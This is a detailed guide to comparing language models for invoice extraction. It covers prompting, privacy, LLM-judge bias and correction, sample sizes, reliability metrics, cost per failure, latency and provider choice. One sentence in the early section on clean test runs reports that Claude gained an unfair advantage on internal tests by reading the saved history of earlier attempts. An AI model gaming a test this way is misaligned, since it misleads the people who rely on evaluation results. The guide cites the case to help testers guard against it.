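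Using the same prompt for both models can be unfair. If the firm has spent a year refining its prompt for A, that prompt may suit B badly, and B's score would partly measure how well it works with instructions written for another model. It is fairer to tune a prompt for each model with the same tuning set and the same amount of work, such as one day of a particular employee's time or ten versions of the prompt. The guide also recommends recording each change, the reason for it and its effect.

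The identical prompt is the right choice if the firm will never have time to write a new one, because B's difficulty with the old prompt would also affect the firm's real work. The test should also match other conditions of the planned use, including the tools, the quality of the scans and the limits on time and length.

Each run should also start from a clean state. Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the saved history of earlier attempts. The firm faces a similar risk if the models can search its live database, which contains the clerks' records for last year's invoices. It should give the models a copy of the database without those records.

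### Keeping the invoices private

Invoices contain bank details, prices and sometimes the names and addresses of individuals. Before sending them to an outside company, the firm should check how long the company stores them, in which country, and whether it may train models on them. The same checks apply to software for managing tests if another company hosts it. For teams that must control where their data is stored, Anthropic mentions Langfuse, an open-source tool that a firm can run on its own servers. But the firm still has to send the invoices out if the model runs elsewhere. If that isn't acceptable, it can only test models that it can run itself.

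Another option is to replace each identifying detail with an invented one in the same format, and to make the same change in the checked record. Blanking the details out would change the task, since a model can't copy a supplier name that isn't there. Replacing them takes work, especially on scanned pages, and the firm should make sure that the altered scans are no easier to read than the originals.

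Even if the invoices contain nothing confidential, the firm should keep them and the correct records unpublished, so it can still use them to test future models fairly.

In July 2026 NIST started its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that tests models on data kept from developers. Researchers and other specialists can contribute a dataset with tasks, and NIST tests leading models on it and reports how they compare, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Developers can also submit models.

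The programme is unlikely to help the firm soon. According to NIST's announcement, its first three tasks involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. The first phase accepts only a few outside models and tasks, and NIST warns that results on so few datasets may not predict performance elsewhere. The programme could eventually suit a trade association whose members have similar documents and can't each afford a large test.

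### Marking by program, by people and by a model

Anthropic recommends marking by program where possible, using a model judge where marking needs more flexibility, and having people check the results. A program suits the invoice test because each field has one right value, though it must treat "1,200.00" and "1200" as the same amount. Small marking faults like this can lower a model's score. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, partly because the marking rejected 96.12 when it expected 96.124991. After Anthropic fixed such faults and used a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%.

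The firm can catch many of these faults by running the checked records through its own marking program, which should pass them all. The firm should also read a sample of the models' failures. If every model fails an invoice on every run, the invoice or its checked record is probably faulty.

Other work has no single right answer. If the firm wanted a model to write replies to suppliers, people would have to judge whether each reply was accurate and polite. They shouldn't know which model wrote it, because they may have a favourite. Someone else should remove the models' names, put all the replies in the same format and shuffle them. Two people should judge at least part of the set independently, to show how much the judgments depend on who makes them.

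Even experts often disagree about which answer is better. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which language-technology researchers compared 400 pairs of answers to general requests without knowing which models had written them. The two researchers whose marks were kept gave the same verdict (first answer, second answer or tie) on only 66.5% of the pairs. If two of the firm's markers disagreed that often, the firm would need clearer criteria before it could learn much about the models.

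When a model is the judge, Anthropic advises writing explicit criteria, marking each one in a separate request, and letting the judge answer "unknown" when it lacks information. According to the international guide, testers should check automated marks against human ones on a representative sample. This check also provides the numbers needed to correct the judge's errors.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

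A judge can reject right answers and accept wrong ones. The *true accept rate* is the share of right answers that it accepts, and the *false accept rate* is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If the model's true pass rate is *θ*, the judge will on average report

$$\text{observed rate}=\theta\times\text{true accept rate}+(1-\theta)\times\text{false accept rate}$$

Solving for *θ* gives

$$\theta=\frac{\text{observed rate}-\text{false accept rate}}{\text{true accept rate}-\text{false accept rate}}$$

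Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which make the same two kinds of error. Suppose a judge accepts 88% of a model's outputs, and a comparison with human marks shows that it accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The true pass rate is then (0.88 − 0.20)/(0.95 − 0.20), or about 91%.

The true rate is higher, even though this judge is much more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one, because a good model gives few wrong answers to accept and many right ones to reject. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the true pass rate at which the two kinds of error cancel out, which is 80% for this judge. The judge overstates the pass rates of models below that point and understates those of models above it.

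The correction also makes the result less precise. The firm estimates the two accept rates from a limited number of human marks, and dividing by 0.75 enlarges every error. Lee and colleagues give a formula that combines these sources of uncertainty. Suppose the judge marks 300 outputs, and the firm estimates the accept rates from 100 right and 100 wrong answers that people have marked. The standard error of the corrected pass rate is then about 3.7 points. If people instead marked 200 random outputs from the model, without using the judge, the standard error would be about 2.1 points.

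So for a test of this size, the judge adds work and makes the answer worse. Even if it marked an unlimited number of outputs, the standard error with the same 200 human marks would be 2.7 points. A judge is more useful when there are far too many outputs for people to mark. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether the items in each of 65,704 pairs from reviews of scientific papers were similar. The paper used 164 pairs with human labels to estimate how often GPT-5.4 accepted a pair as similar. It accepted 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 3 of the 94 that were not similar.

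A newer method, *prediction-powered inference*, makes better use of human marks. People mark a random sample of the model's outputs, and the judge marks both that sample and many more. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\text{human rate on the sample}+\lambda\,(\text{judge's rate on the rest}-\text{judge's rate on the sample})$$

The second term corrects for a sample that happened to be easier or harder than usual, and *λ* is smaller for a less reliable judge. In the example, the best value of *λ* is about 0.6. With a very large number of extra outputs, the 200 human marks would give an estimate as precise as about 364 human marks alone. The firm would have less to mark by hand, but it would still need people to mark a sample from every model it tests.

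### When the judge favours one model

A judge whose errors favour one model can reverse the ranking, as a faulty automated test can. Suppose the true pass rates are 90% for A and 95% for B. The judge accepts 95% of B's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, but it is biased towards A's style and accepts 99% of A's right answers and half of its wrong ones. A then scores about 94% and B about 91%.

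| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Judge's raw marks | 94.1% | 91.3% |
| Corrected with B's accept rates for both | 98.8% | 95.0% |
| Corrected with separate accept rates | 90.0% | 95.0% |

The raw marks put A ahead by nearly 3 points. If the firm measures the accept rates only on B's answers and uses them for both models, A's false lead grows to almost 4 points. To rank the models correctly, the firm has to measure the accept rates separately for each one.

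LLM judges have ranked real models in the wrong order. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points better, but one judge put it 12.7 points behind and another 11.5. Using the same accept rates for both models increased these false deficits to 33.0 and 21.8 points, and using separate rates gave intervals too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8.

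Lee and colleagues defend the 1978 correction because it remains valid when the test contains a different mix of right and wrong answers from the human-marked sample. That requires the judge's errors to depend only on whether an answer is right. Fiedler's biology results show that this assumption can fail badly when a firm compares models. One of the two judges accepted Gemma's right and wrong answers at rates only 9 points apart, compared with 38 points for Qwen's. A buyer should therefore measure the judge's accept rates for right and wrong answers separately for each candidate, and have people do the marking if the two rates are close for any of them.

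Models used as judges often favour their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, shown without names and in random order. A model's own answer may really be the best, so the researchers compared the place each model gave its own answer with the places the other seven gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The difference ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

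Hiding the names doesn't prevent this bias. On 200 of the questions, the bias was slightly smaller when the judges could see who had written each answer. Removing the marking criteria also made little difference. The judges also preferred long answers, and doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in their rankings. Doctors had not finished their review of the answers, so the study can't show whose rankings were closer to expert opinion.

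A judge model's bias toward its own answers can also depend on whether it ranks or scores them. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a scale from 0 to 5. This can happen when a judge gives every answer a low score but still ranks its own first. A bias measured from rankings may therefore not be the same size when a buyer asks the judge for separate pass-or-fail verdicts.

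If a judge favors its own answers, replacing it with another model from the same company may not solve the problem. Awuni and colleagues tested four families of older open models and let no judge mark its own answers. When the judges compared pairs of answers, each family still got 3.4 to 8.4 points more support from its own family's judge than from the other judges. This may be partly because the judges could predict text from their own family more easily. The verdict also changed in 55.4% of cases when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers.

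This bias is clearer in some studies than in others. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, had several models judge the same answers and found no strong sign that they favoured their own model families. But *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found self-preference in every image-reading model it tested, which matters for anyone who wants a model to judge work on scanned documents.

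The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a company that makes none of the candidates. If the judge compares two answers side by side, the firm should run the comparison in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie. These steps don't remove the judge's bias toward longer answers, and the firm still needs to check each candidate's marks against human ones. For invoices, the firm can avoid these problems by replacing the judge with a program that compares each record with the checked one.

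### A few dozen tasks or a thousand?

The right size for a test depends on how small a difference it needs to detect. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 tasks to find large effects, and says that teams put off testing because they believe they need hundreds. Miller recommends at least 1,000 to detect a gap of 3 points.

The table shows how many invoices the firm would need for an 80% chance of a significant result if B's true pass rate is 95% and A also fails half of the invoices that B fails.

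| A's true pass rate | Gap | Invoices needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 35 points | 18 |
| 75% | 20 points | 42 |
| 85% | 10 points | 110 |
| 90% | 5 points | 306 |
| 93% | 2 points | 1,365 |

(The exact sign test needs somewhat more, especially in the first two rows.) A few dozen tasks can show that a model can't do the job or that a new prompt has made its results much worse, but not which of two good models is better. The firm should base the size of its test on the smallest gap that would change its decision. If it would pay B's higher price only for a 10-point improvement, about 110 invoices are enough.

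Starting small is still sensible. The 40 invoices in the tuning set will expose unclear instructions, faulty marking and any candidate that clearly can't do the work. The firm can then fix the faults, drop the weakest models and spend its money on a larger choosing set for the two or three that remain. This avoids the delay that worries Anthropic, as long as nobody treats how the remaining models ranked on the first 40 invoices as settled.

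The larger test can also cost much less than it seems, because the clerks don't have to check all 306 invoices. If A and B produce the same record for an invoice, that invoice can't be discordant, so a program can compare the records and send the clerks only the invoices where they differ. With the pass rates and overlap assumed here, the models would be discordant on about 31 invoices and would both fail about 8 more, perhaps in different ways. The clerks would check at most about 38 invoices, which at $1.50 each costs $57 instead of $459.

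This shortcut measures the difference between the models' pass rates but not the rates themselves, because it misses any mistake both models make in the same way. To estimate how many records will need correcting each month, the clerks would also have to check a random sample of the invoices on which the models agree. The shortcut works only when a program can tell whether two outputs mean the same thing, so it suits database records much better than letters to suppliers.

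## How are reliability, cost and speed measured?

Besides each model's pass rate, the firm needs to know whether the model would get the same invoice right again, what each record costs and how long it takes. It can measure all three with the test it has already built by repeating some of the runs and logging the cost and time of each run.

### Passing every time or at least once

*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark in which models serve simulated customers of shops and airlines, introduced a measure called *pass^k*. This is the chance that a model passes the same task on all of *k* runs, averaged over the tasks. An older measure from programming tests, *pass@k*, is the chance that it passes on at least one of *k* runs. If *x* is the model's chance of passing a particular task on one run, then

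$$\text{pass\textasciicircum}k=\text{E}[x^k],\qquad \text{pass@}k=1-\text{E}[(1-x)^k]$$

where E means the average over tasks. When *k* is 1, both are the ordinary pass rate.

Two models with the same pass rate can differ greatly on these measures. For example, model C might have a 95% chance of passing each invoice, while model D always passes the same 95% of invoices and always fails the rest.

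| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 95% | 95% |
| pass^8 | 66% | 95% |
| pass@8 | over 99.9% | 95% |
| Chance of passing eight different random invoices | 66% | 66% |

C's pass^8 is 0.95⁸, or 66%. C and D are the two extremes, so any other model with a 95% pass rate has a pass^8 between 66% and 95%.

Pass^k suits repeated tasks, such as a report generated nightly from the same instructions, or a question many customers ask that should always get the same answer. When a program can check whether the model succeeded, as with code that has thorough tests, pass@k is more suitable because the model can keep trying until an attempt passes.

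The firm processes each invoice once, so it would have about 50 wrong records in every 1,000 with either model, but how it could catch them depends on the model. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that targeted remedies are possible when failures occur on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, but not when they are unpredictable. The point about fixed failures applies to model D. If D fails only on handwritten invoices, the firm can send those to a clerk.

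The second half is too pessimistic for invoices, because the firm could run C twice on each one and compare the records. If C's errors are independent, both runs would be wrong on only 0.25% of invoices, and exactly one would be wrong on 9.5%. Clerks would check about 95 records in every 1,000, and at most two or three incorrect records would get through. Running D twice would catch none of its errors if it made the same mistakes both times.

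To estimate these measures, a tester runs each task *n* times and counts the passes, *c*. The *τ-bench* formulas are

$$\text{pass\textasciicircum}k=\text{E}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right],\qquad \text{pass@}k=1-\text{E}\left[\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The first fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs in which every run passed. If a model passes an invoice on four runs out of five, six of the ten possible pairs of runs consist of two passes, so the estimate of pass^2 for that invoice is 60%. Squaring the measured 80% would give 64%. This method overestimates pass^2 on average, because chance variation in a measured rate raises the average of its square. Raising the overall pass rate to the power of *k* gives the lowest value that pass^k could have, because it treats every model like C.

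The formulas need at least *k* runs of each task, so five runs per invoice can't give an estimate of pass^8.

*SEATauBench* (2026), a version of the customer service test in Southeast Asian languages, measures consistency by dividing pass^3 by the pass rate. The ratio is 0.90 for C and 1 for D. This makes consistency easier to compare between models with different pass rates, but a weak model that always passes the same few tasks also gets a 1.

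### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, take a broader view. They work at Princeton University and borrow ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures are dangerous. Their twelve measures fall under four headings:

| Heading | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, involve the same kinds of action, follow the same order and use similar resources |
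| Robustness | How far accuracy falls when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the model's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two |
| Safety | How often the model breaks set rules, and how serious the violations are |

One measure of outcome consistency averages (2*p̂* − 1)² over the tasks, where *p̂* is the model's pass rate on a task over repeated runs. A task scores 1 if the model always passes or always fails it, and 0.36 if the model passes four runs out of five. With only five runs, this somewhat overstates consistency, since a model with a 50% chance of passing each task on every run would average 0.2 instead of 0.

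The published study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of web research and file handling, and 26 from *τ-bench*, running every task five times. The researchers then reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats. After each task, they asked the model how confident it was in its work. An earlier round covered 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, according to the comment to NIST.

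Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over those two years. The overall reliability score, an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, improved moderately on *τ-bench* and hardly at all on GAIA. Models often failed tasks they had passed on another run, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Most models handled tool failures and changed formats well, but many did worse when instructions were reworded.

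The newer models' stated confidence was closer to their actual success rates. On GAIA, though, their confidence was no better than older models' at separating successes from failures. Newer models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation on *τ-bench* was a wrong charge or refund, which is similar to the mistake the invoice firm fears.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average can hide a rare disaster. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) builds on their headings and adds two, recoverability and governability, for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory. These are roughly how well people can undo a system's mistakes and how well they can keep control of it.

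The study reports twelve measures, but its evidence is narrow. It covers two benchmarks with one harness each, and the 26 *τ-bench* tasks are too few to separate similar models. The researchers dropped 24 of the original 50 tasks because of faults such as wrong answer keys, which made models look overconfident when they were right. They used a language model to judge safety violations. They set the temperature to zero for models that allowed it, which may make those models look more consistent than they would be in ordinary use. Figures quoted from an early version of the paper may be wrong, because the researchers later corrected an error in how they calculated outcome consistency.

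A buyer can pick the measures that fit the job. The firm writes its own instructions and can keep them fixed, so sensitivity to wording matters less to it than to a company whose customers type their own requests. Confidence could matter a great deal. Suppose B gets 50 of 1,000 records wrong and the clerks have time to check 100. Checking the 100 records where B states the lowest confidence would catch about five of the errors if confidence were unrelated to accuracy, but might catch 40 if confidence separated right from wrong well. The firm can test this by having each model give a confidence figure with every record.

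### Why the price per token misleads

Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token, with a higher price for text the model produces than for text the customer sends. Models use very different numbers of tokens for the same work, so these prices alone aren't enough to compare costs.

Many models produce long reasoning before they answer, and the customer pays for it at the output price, often without seeing it. In *Switchcraft* (2026), which describes a program that picks a model for each request, GPT-5-nano produced an average of 272 output tokens per request, of which 206 were hidden reasoning. Its visible answers were as short as those of the most concise models, but the customer paid for about four times as many output tokens as they saw. Models also divide text into tokens differently. Qwen-3.5-9B turned the same requests into about twice as many input tokens as the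 GPT models did.

On long tasks, models can differ greatly in how many tokens they use. Terminal-Bench reports that Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run and Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. Sonnet 5's run would therefore cost more unless its average price per token was less than a third of Opus 5's.

*The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on nine kinds of task to measure how often such differences make the model with the lower listed price cost more to use. This happened in 21.8% of the comparisons between two models, by up to 28 times. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) reports that a later version of the study, with 336 comparisons, found such reversals in roughly one in three.

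A low price also doesn't help if the model can't do the work. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) compared five models with low token prices against Claude Opus 5.5. Two of the five, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax M2.5, scored 0 out of 30 on command-line tasks.

Moon measured the actual cost of answering 30 problems from a 2026 mathematics competition. The table shows three models at their default settings. Sonnet 5 answered each problem five times, and the other two models answered each problem once.

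| Model | Correct answers | Average cost | Median cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28 of 30 | 2.3 cents | 1.8 cents | 8.9 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 137 of 150 | 7.0 cents | 4.1 cents | 53.3 cents |
| Claude Fable 5 | 30 of 30 | 21.6 cents | 10.5 cents | 198.9 cents |

The average cost is well above the median because a few answers took far more reasoning than the rest. One answer accounted for 31% of Fable 5's total bill. A firm that planned its budget from a typical request would set aside too little, and one that tested only a few requests might miss the expensive ones. The average is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 11 to 37 cents for Fable 5. Fable 5 cost about nine times as much as Terra and got two more answers right, a difference too small to show that it is better at these problems (sign test, p = 0.5).

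Settings can also affect cost. In some requests, Moon explicitly set Sonnet 5's effort to high, which the documentation listed as the default. Those requests cost 15% more on average than requests that left the setting out, with no detectable gain in accuracy. Moon always queued the explicit request first, so the order may have contributed to the difference.

The firm should therefore take its costs from the bill for its own test and note the settings and the date. Prices also change. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), the prices recorded for eight of the 14 models were conditional, due to expire, recently cut or different from the billing service's list prices.

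### Adding the cost of failures

The cheapest model to run may still be the most expensive to use, because someone has to deal with its mistakes. If *m* is what the model costs per task, *f* is its failure rate and *L* is the average cost of a failure, then

$$\text{expected cost per task}=m+fL$$

Suppose that an expensive model fails less often than a cheap one. Setting their expected costs equal and solving for *L* gives the cost of a failure at which they break even:

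$$L^{*}=\frac{m_{\text{expensive}}-m_{\text{cheap}}}{f_{\text{cheap}}-f_{\text{expensive}}}$$

If a failure costs more than *L*\*, the expensive model is the better buy.

Some testers instead divide the model's cost per run by its pass rate to get the cost per correct answer. This figure is right if the firm notices every failure at no cost and each retry is as likely to pass as the first run, since a model with pass rate *p* then needs 1/*p* runs on average to succeed. But a model that always fails handwritten invoices will fail them on every retry, and a clerk has to spend time finding the wrong invoice records.

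Amazon's Ergo, a model that it released in December 2026, shows how much the cost of a failure matters. On coding tasks drawn from its own businesses, Amazon (2026) reports pass rates of 65.4% for Ergo and 85.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. Ergo cost $1.41 per task, which its cloud division puts at a tenth of the cost of Opus, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). If Opus costs *m* per task, the break-even point is

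$$L^{*}=\frac{m-0.1m}{0.346-0.147}\approx 4.5m$$

Opus is therefore worth paying for only if a failure costs more than about $64, which is about 4.5 times Opus's price of $14.10 per task.

| Cost of a failure | Expected cost with Ergo | Expected cost with Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1.41 | $14.10 |
| $30 | $11.79 | $18.51 |
| $64 | $23.55 | $23.51 |
| $150 | $53.31 | $36.15 |

Opus is probably cheaper if a failed task wastes half a day of a programmer's time, and Ergo if an automatic test catches the failure and nobody is waiting for the result.

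The gap in pass rates affects this result much more than the exact price ratio does. Even if Ergo were free, the break-even cost of a failure would rise only from 4.5 to 5.0 times Opus's cost per task, whereas it would rise to 6.0 times if the true gap were 15 points instead of 20. The gap also depends heavily on the work. In Amazon's table, Ergo leads Opus by 74.2% to 71.3% on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, so no failure cost would justify paying more for Opus on similar work. On an early version of Terminal-Bench-Science, Ergo trails by 21.3% to 61.2%. With that gap and the same price ratio, Opus is worth its price if a failure costs at least 2.3 times as much as Opus does per task.

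Even the price ratio may not carry over to other work. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, the programmer Adam Bien ran both models once to turn a podcast transcript into titles, links and a summary. Opus cost $1.04 and Ergo between $0.21 and $0.35, so Ergo was three to five times cheaper instead of ten. Ergo used 23% more output tokens for a slightly shorter result. Bien thought Opus did better work and was worth the extra money. One run on one transcript can't establish a general ratio, but it costs about a dollar and is a better guide to Bien's own work than Amazon's coding tasks are.

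### What the invoices cost

Suppose that A costs the firm 2 cents per invoice and B costs 10 cents, and that a clerk's time to correct a wrong record costs $1.50. With the pass rates from the first 40 invoices, the expected costs are:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Model | $0.020 | $0.100 |
| Failures | 10% × $1.50 = $0.150 | 5% × $1.50 = $0.075 |
| **Total per invoice** | **$0.170** | **$0.175** |

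B makes half as many mistakes as A but costs slightly more overall. For 1,000 invoices a month, the firm would pay $170 with A and $175 with B. The two cost the same when a failure costs $0.08/0.05, or $1.60.

The pass rates are too uncertain for this $5 difference to mean much. The 95% interval for the gap between them runs from about 5 points in A's favour to 15 points in B's, so B could cost from about $140 a month less than A to about $150 more. The model prices add almost no uncertainty, since the firm can read them off its bill.

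The $1.50 also covers only mistakes that a clerk finds, and a missed mistake can cost more. (If clerks check every record anyway, the cost of checking is the same for both models and doesn't affect the comparison.) Suppose one wrong record in 100 leads to a $100 overpayment that the firm never recovers. The average cost of a failure then rises from $1.50 to $2.50. A's expected cost becomes $0.27 and B's becomes $0.225, so B is now the cheaper model.

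This calculation treats the two models' mistakes as equally serious. If they aren't, the firm should estimate a separate rate and cost for each kind of mistake and add up the results. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* warns that most failures of AI agents are harmless but a few are catastrophic, and a small test is poor at finding those few. Even if none of the 40 invoices had produced an expensive mistake, the true rate could be as high as about 7%, by the rule of three. The firm can better estimate what mistakes cost from its own records of past overpayments.

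### How long a run takes

Three measurements describe a model's speed. The *time to first output* runs from the moment someone sends a request until the first token arrives. *Throughput* is the number of tokens per second after that. The *total time* runs until the answer is complete, and for a single request it is roughly

$$\text{time to first output}+\frac{\text{output tokens}}{\text{throughput}}$$

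A model that writes faster can still take longer to finish if it writes more. At 400 tokens per second, a model takes 10 seconds to write a 4,000-token answer, while a model that needs only 500 tokens finishes in 5 seconds at 100 tokens per second.

The Rundown AI reports that Amazon's cloud division advertises more than 400 tokens per second for Ergo and says Ergo finished its coding tasks about 3.5 times as fast as Opus 5.5. But on Bien's podcast job, both models took about 3.7 minutes. Ergo sent more requests (22 against 19) and produced more tokens, and some of the time was probably spent fetching web pages, which a faster model can't speed up.

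Which measure of speed matters depends on who is waiting. Someone chatting with a model notices the time to first output. A clerk who needs a finished record before starting the next one cares about the total time. If the firm processes its invoices overnight, a few extra seconds per invoice don't matter.

Averages also hide slow runs, which may make people give up or cause other software to stop waiting. Testers therefore report *percentiles*. One run in 20 takes longer than the 95th percentile. A small test contains few slow runs, so it gives a poor estimate of that percentile.

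A cautious firm can use the slowest run in the test as an upper estimate of the 95th percentile. This estimate is too low only if every run was faster than the true 95th percentile. Each run has a 95% chance of that, and 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05, so the firm needs 59 independent runs to keep the risk below 5%. With 40 runs, the slowest would exceed the true 95th percentile 87% of the time, and with 20 runs, only 64% of the time. For the 99th percentile, the firm would need 299 runs. A model likewise has to pass 59 tasks without a failure to demonstrate a 95% pass rate.

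The slowest of the 59 runs may take far longer than the true 95th percentile, so the test shows only that the percentile is probably no higher than that run's time. The runs should also resemble the real work. If the firm sends all 59 requests within a few minutes on a quiet evening, they will share the same conditions, and the firm will learn little about speed on a busy afternoon. It should spread the requests over several working days and include both long and short invoices.

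### The same model from different providers

When a model's weights are public, many companies can run it, so buyers also have to choose a provider. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied requests from the last three months of 2025 that passed through AI Ping, which routes them to different providers. For popular models, most providers charged within 5% of the official price. Their speeds differed much more, and a model's own developer wasn't always the fastest.

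Across about a million requests to DeepSeek-V3.2, routing among providers gave about 90% higher average throughput than going directly to the developer. Routing about 1.5 million requests to Qwen3-32B cut the bill by 38%, from 7,355 yuan to 4,577. Both results compare routing with an estimate of how the official service would have handled the same requests. They don't come from controlled trials, and they don't show that the answers were equally good.

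The share of slow responses also varied, from under 0.3% of requests at some providers to nearly 5% at others. These figures combine all the models that a provider offers, so the mix of models may explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues don't publish their threshold for "slow". Several of them work for the company behind AI Ping, which benefits if customers believe that providers differ.

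Even a small share of slow responses matters when one job needs many requests. If a job needs 20 requests, one after another, and each has an independent 0.3% chance of being slow, about 6% of jobs will include at least one slow response. If the chance is 5%, about 64% of jobs will.

Old speed measurements may no longer apply, because several models responded faster at the end of the study than in the first week after a provider listed them. Some providers also sent an empty reply or an error message with the code that normally means success. A firm whose software relied on that code could record a failed request as a finished invoice.

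A very low price may mean the model isn't the one advertised. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) tested 20 services that resell access to well-known models. Some answers didn't match the official model's behaviour at seven of the ten cheap services, and at two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With so few services, the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.07). A reseller that passed could also still have been substituting a similar model some of the time. The firm should run its test through the provider it intends to use, since a pass rate measured elsewhere may have come from a different model.

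## How should the results decide which model to use?

The firm can now measure each candidate's pass rate, cost and speed on its own invoices. It still has to use those figures to choose a model, preferably without testing every candidate thoroughly or arguing afterwards about what the results mean.

### From a long list to one model

The firm can narrow the field in six steps, starting with the cheapest:

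1. Exclude any model that breaks a hard limit, such as a ban on sending invoices abroad. A high pass rate can't make up for that, and the providers' documents usually settle the question.
2. Make a shortlist from the top tier of public benchmarks with similar tasks. Ignore the order within the tier, and include at least one cheap model.
3. Run a pilot on the 40 invoices of the tuning set, and drop any model that is about 20 points or more behind the best.
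4. Write down a rule for choosing between the two or three that remain.
5. Test them on fresh invoices and apply the rule.
6. Try the winner on live work for a few weeks, with a clerk checking every record.

The pilot can also rule out a model on price alone. In the first test, A cost 17 cents per invoice, including the cost of its mistakes. Any model that costs more than 17 cents per invoice to run would be more expensive than A even if it made no mistakes, so it needs no further testing.

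The live trial shows whether the test resembled the real work. Suppose a model passes 91% of 400 test invoices and the trial covers 200 live ones. Chance would rarely make the two pass rates differ by more than 5 points, so a live rate below 86% would suggest that the real invoices are harder than the test invoices or that the setup has changed.

### Dropping weak candidates early

Statisticians call this kind of search *best-arm identification*. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, and the problem of a gambler who has to find the best machine with a limited number of coins. Here the models are the machines and the runs are the coins. *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards* (2026) lists two well-known methods. Successive Rejects, from 2010, drops the worst candidate after each round, and Sequential Halving, from 2013, drops the worse half.

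These methods save runs because weak candidates are easy to spot. By the sample-size formula, it takes about one-sixteenth as many tasks to show that a model is 20 points behind as to show that it is 5 points behind, if the variance is the same. Suppose the firm has eight candidates and wants to compare the best two on 400 fresh invoices:

| Round | Models | Invoices per model | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
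| 1 | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 100 | 400 |
| 3 | 2 | 400 | 800 |
| **Total** | | | **1,600** |

Early elimination halves the 3,200 runs needed to test all eight models on 400 invoices. At $10 a run, which is realistic for long agent tasks, that saves $16,000. At 5 cents a run it saves only $80, and the first two rounds use another 150 invoices, which cost $225 to check. For work like the firm's, early elimination saves money only if the early rounds reuse invoices that the clerks have already checked.

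The main risk is dropping the best model by bad luck. If the best model has a true pass rate of 95% and at least five of the other seven have 75%, the chance of dropping it in the first round is under 1%. If the best model has 92% and the other seven all have 90%, the chance is about a third, but dropping it then lowers the firm's pass rate by only 2 percentage points.

*On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation* (2024) distinguishes between maximising the chance of finding the best model with a fixed number of runs and minimising the number of runs needed to reach a fixed chance of finding it. *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (2026), which is about choosing models for AI agents, also describes searching for a model within a set distance of the best, or for all models above a quality threshold. One of these more modest goals would suit most buyers better, because separating the last two good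 candidates takes the most runs and brings the least benefit.

Looking at the results early is safe for dropping weak models but not for declaring a winner. If the firm ran an ordinary significance test after each of five equal batches and stopped at the first significant result, it would find a difference between two equal models about 14% of the time instead of 5%.

### The decision on 400 invoices

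After the pilot, A and B are the only candidates left. B costs 8 cents more per invoice, and a wrong record costs $1.50 to correct. B therefore repays its price only if its pass rate is higher by at least

$$\frac{0.08}{1.50}=5.3\text{ points}$$

Before the test, the firm writes down that it will buy B if the measured gap is larger than this and A otherwise. It then draws 400 new invoices at random and runs both models on them:

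| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 354 | 10 |
| **A fails** | 18 | 18 |

A passes 364 invoices (91%) and B passes 372 (93%). The gap is 2 points, with a standard error of 1.3 and a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 4.6. The sign test on the 28 discordant invoices gives a p-value of 0.18, so the firm still can't say with confidence which model is more accurate.

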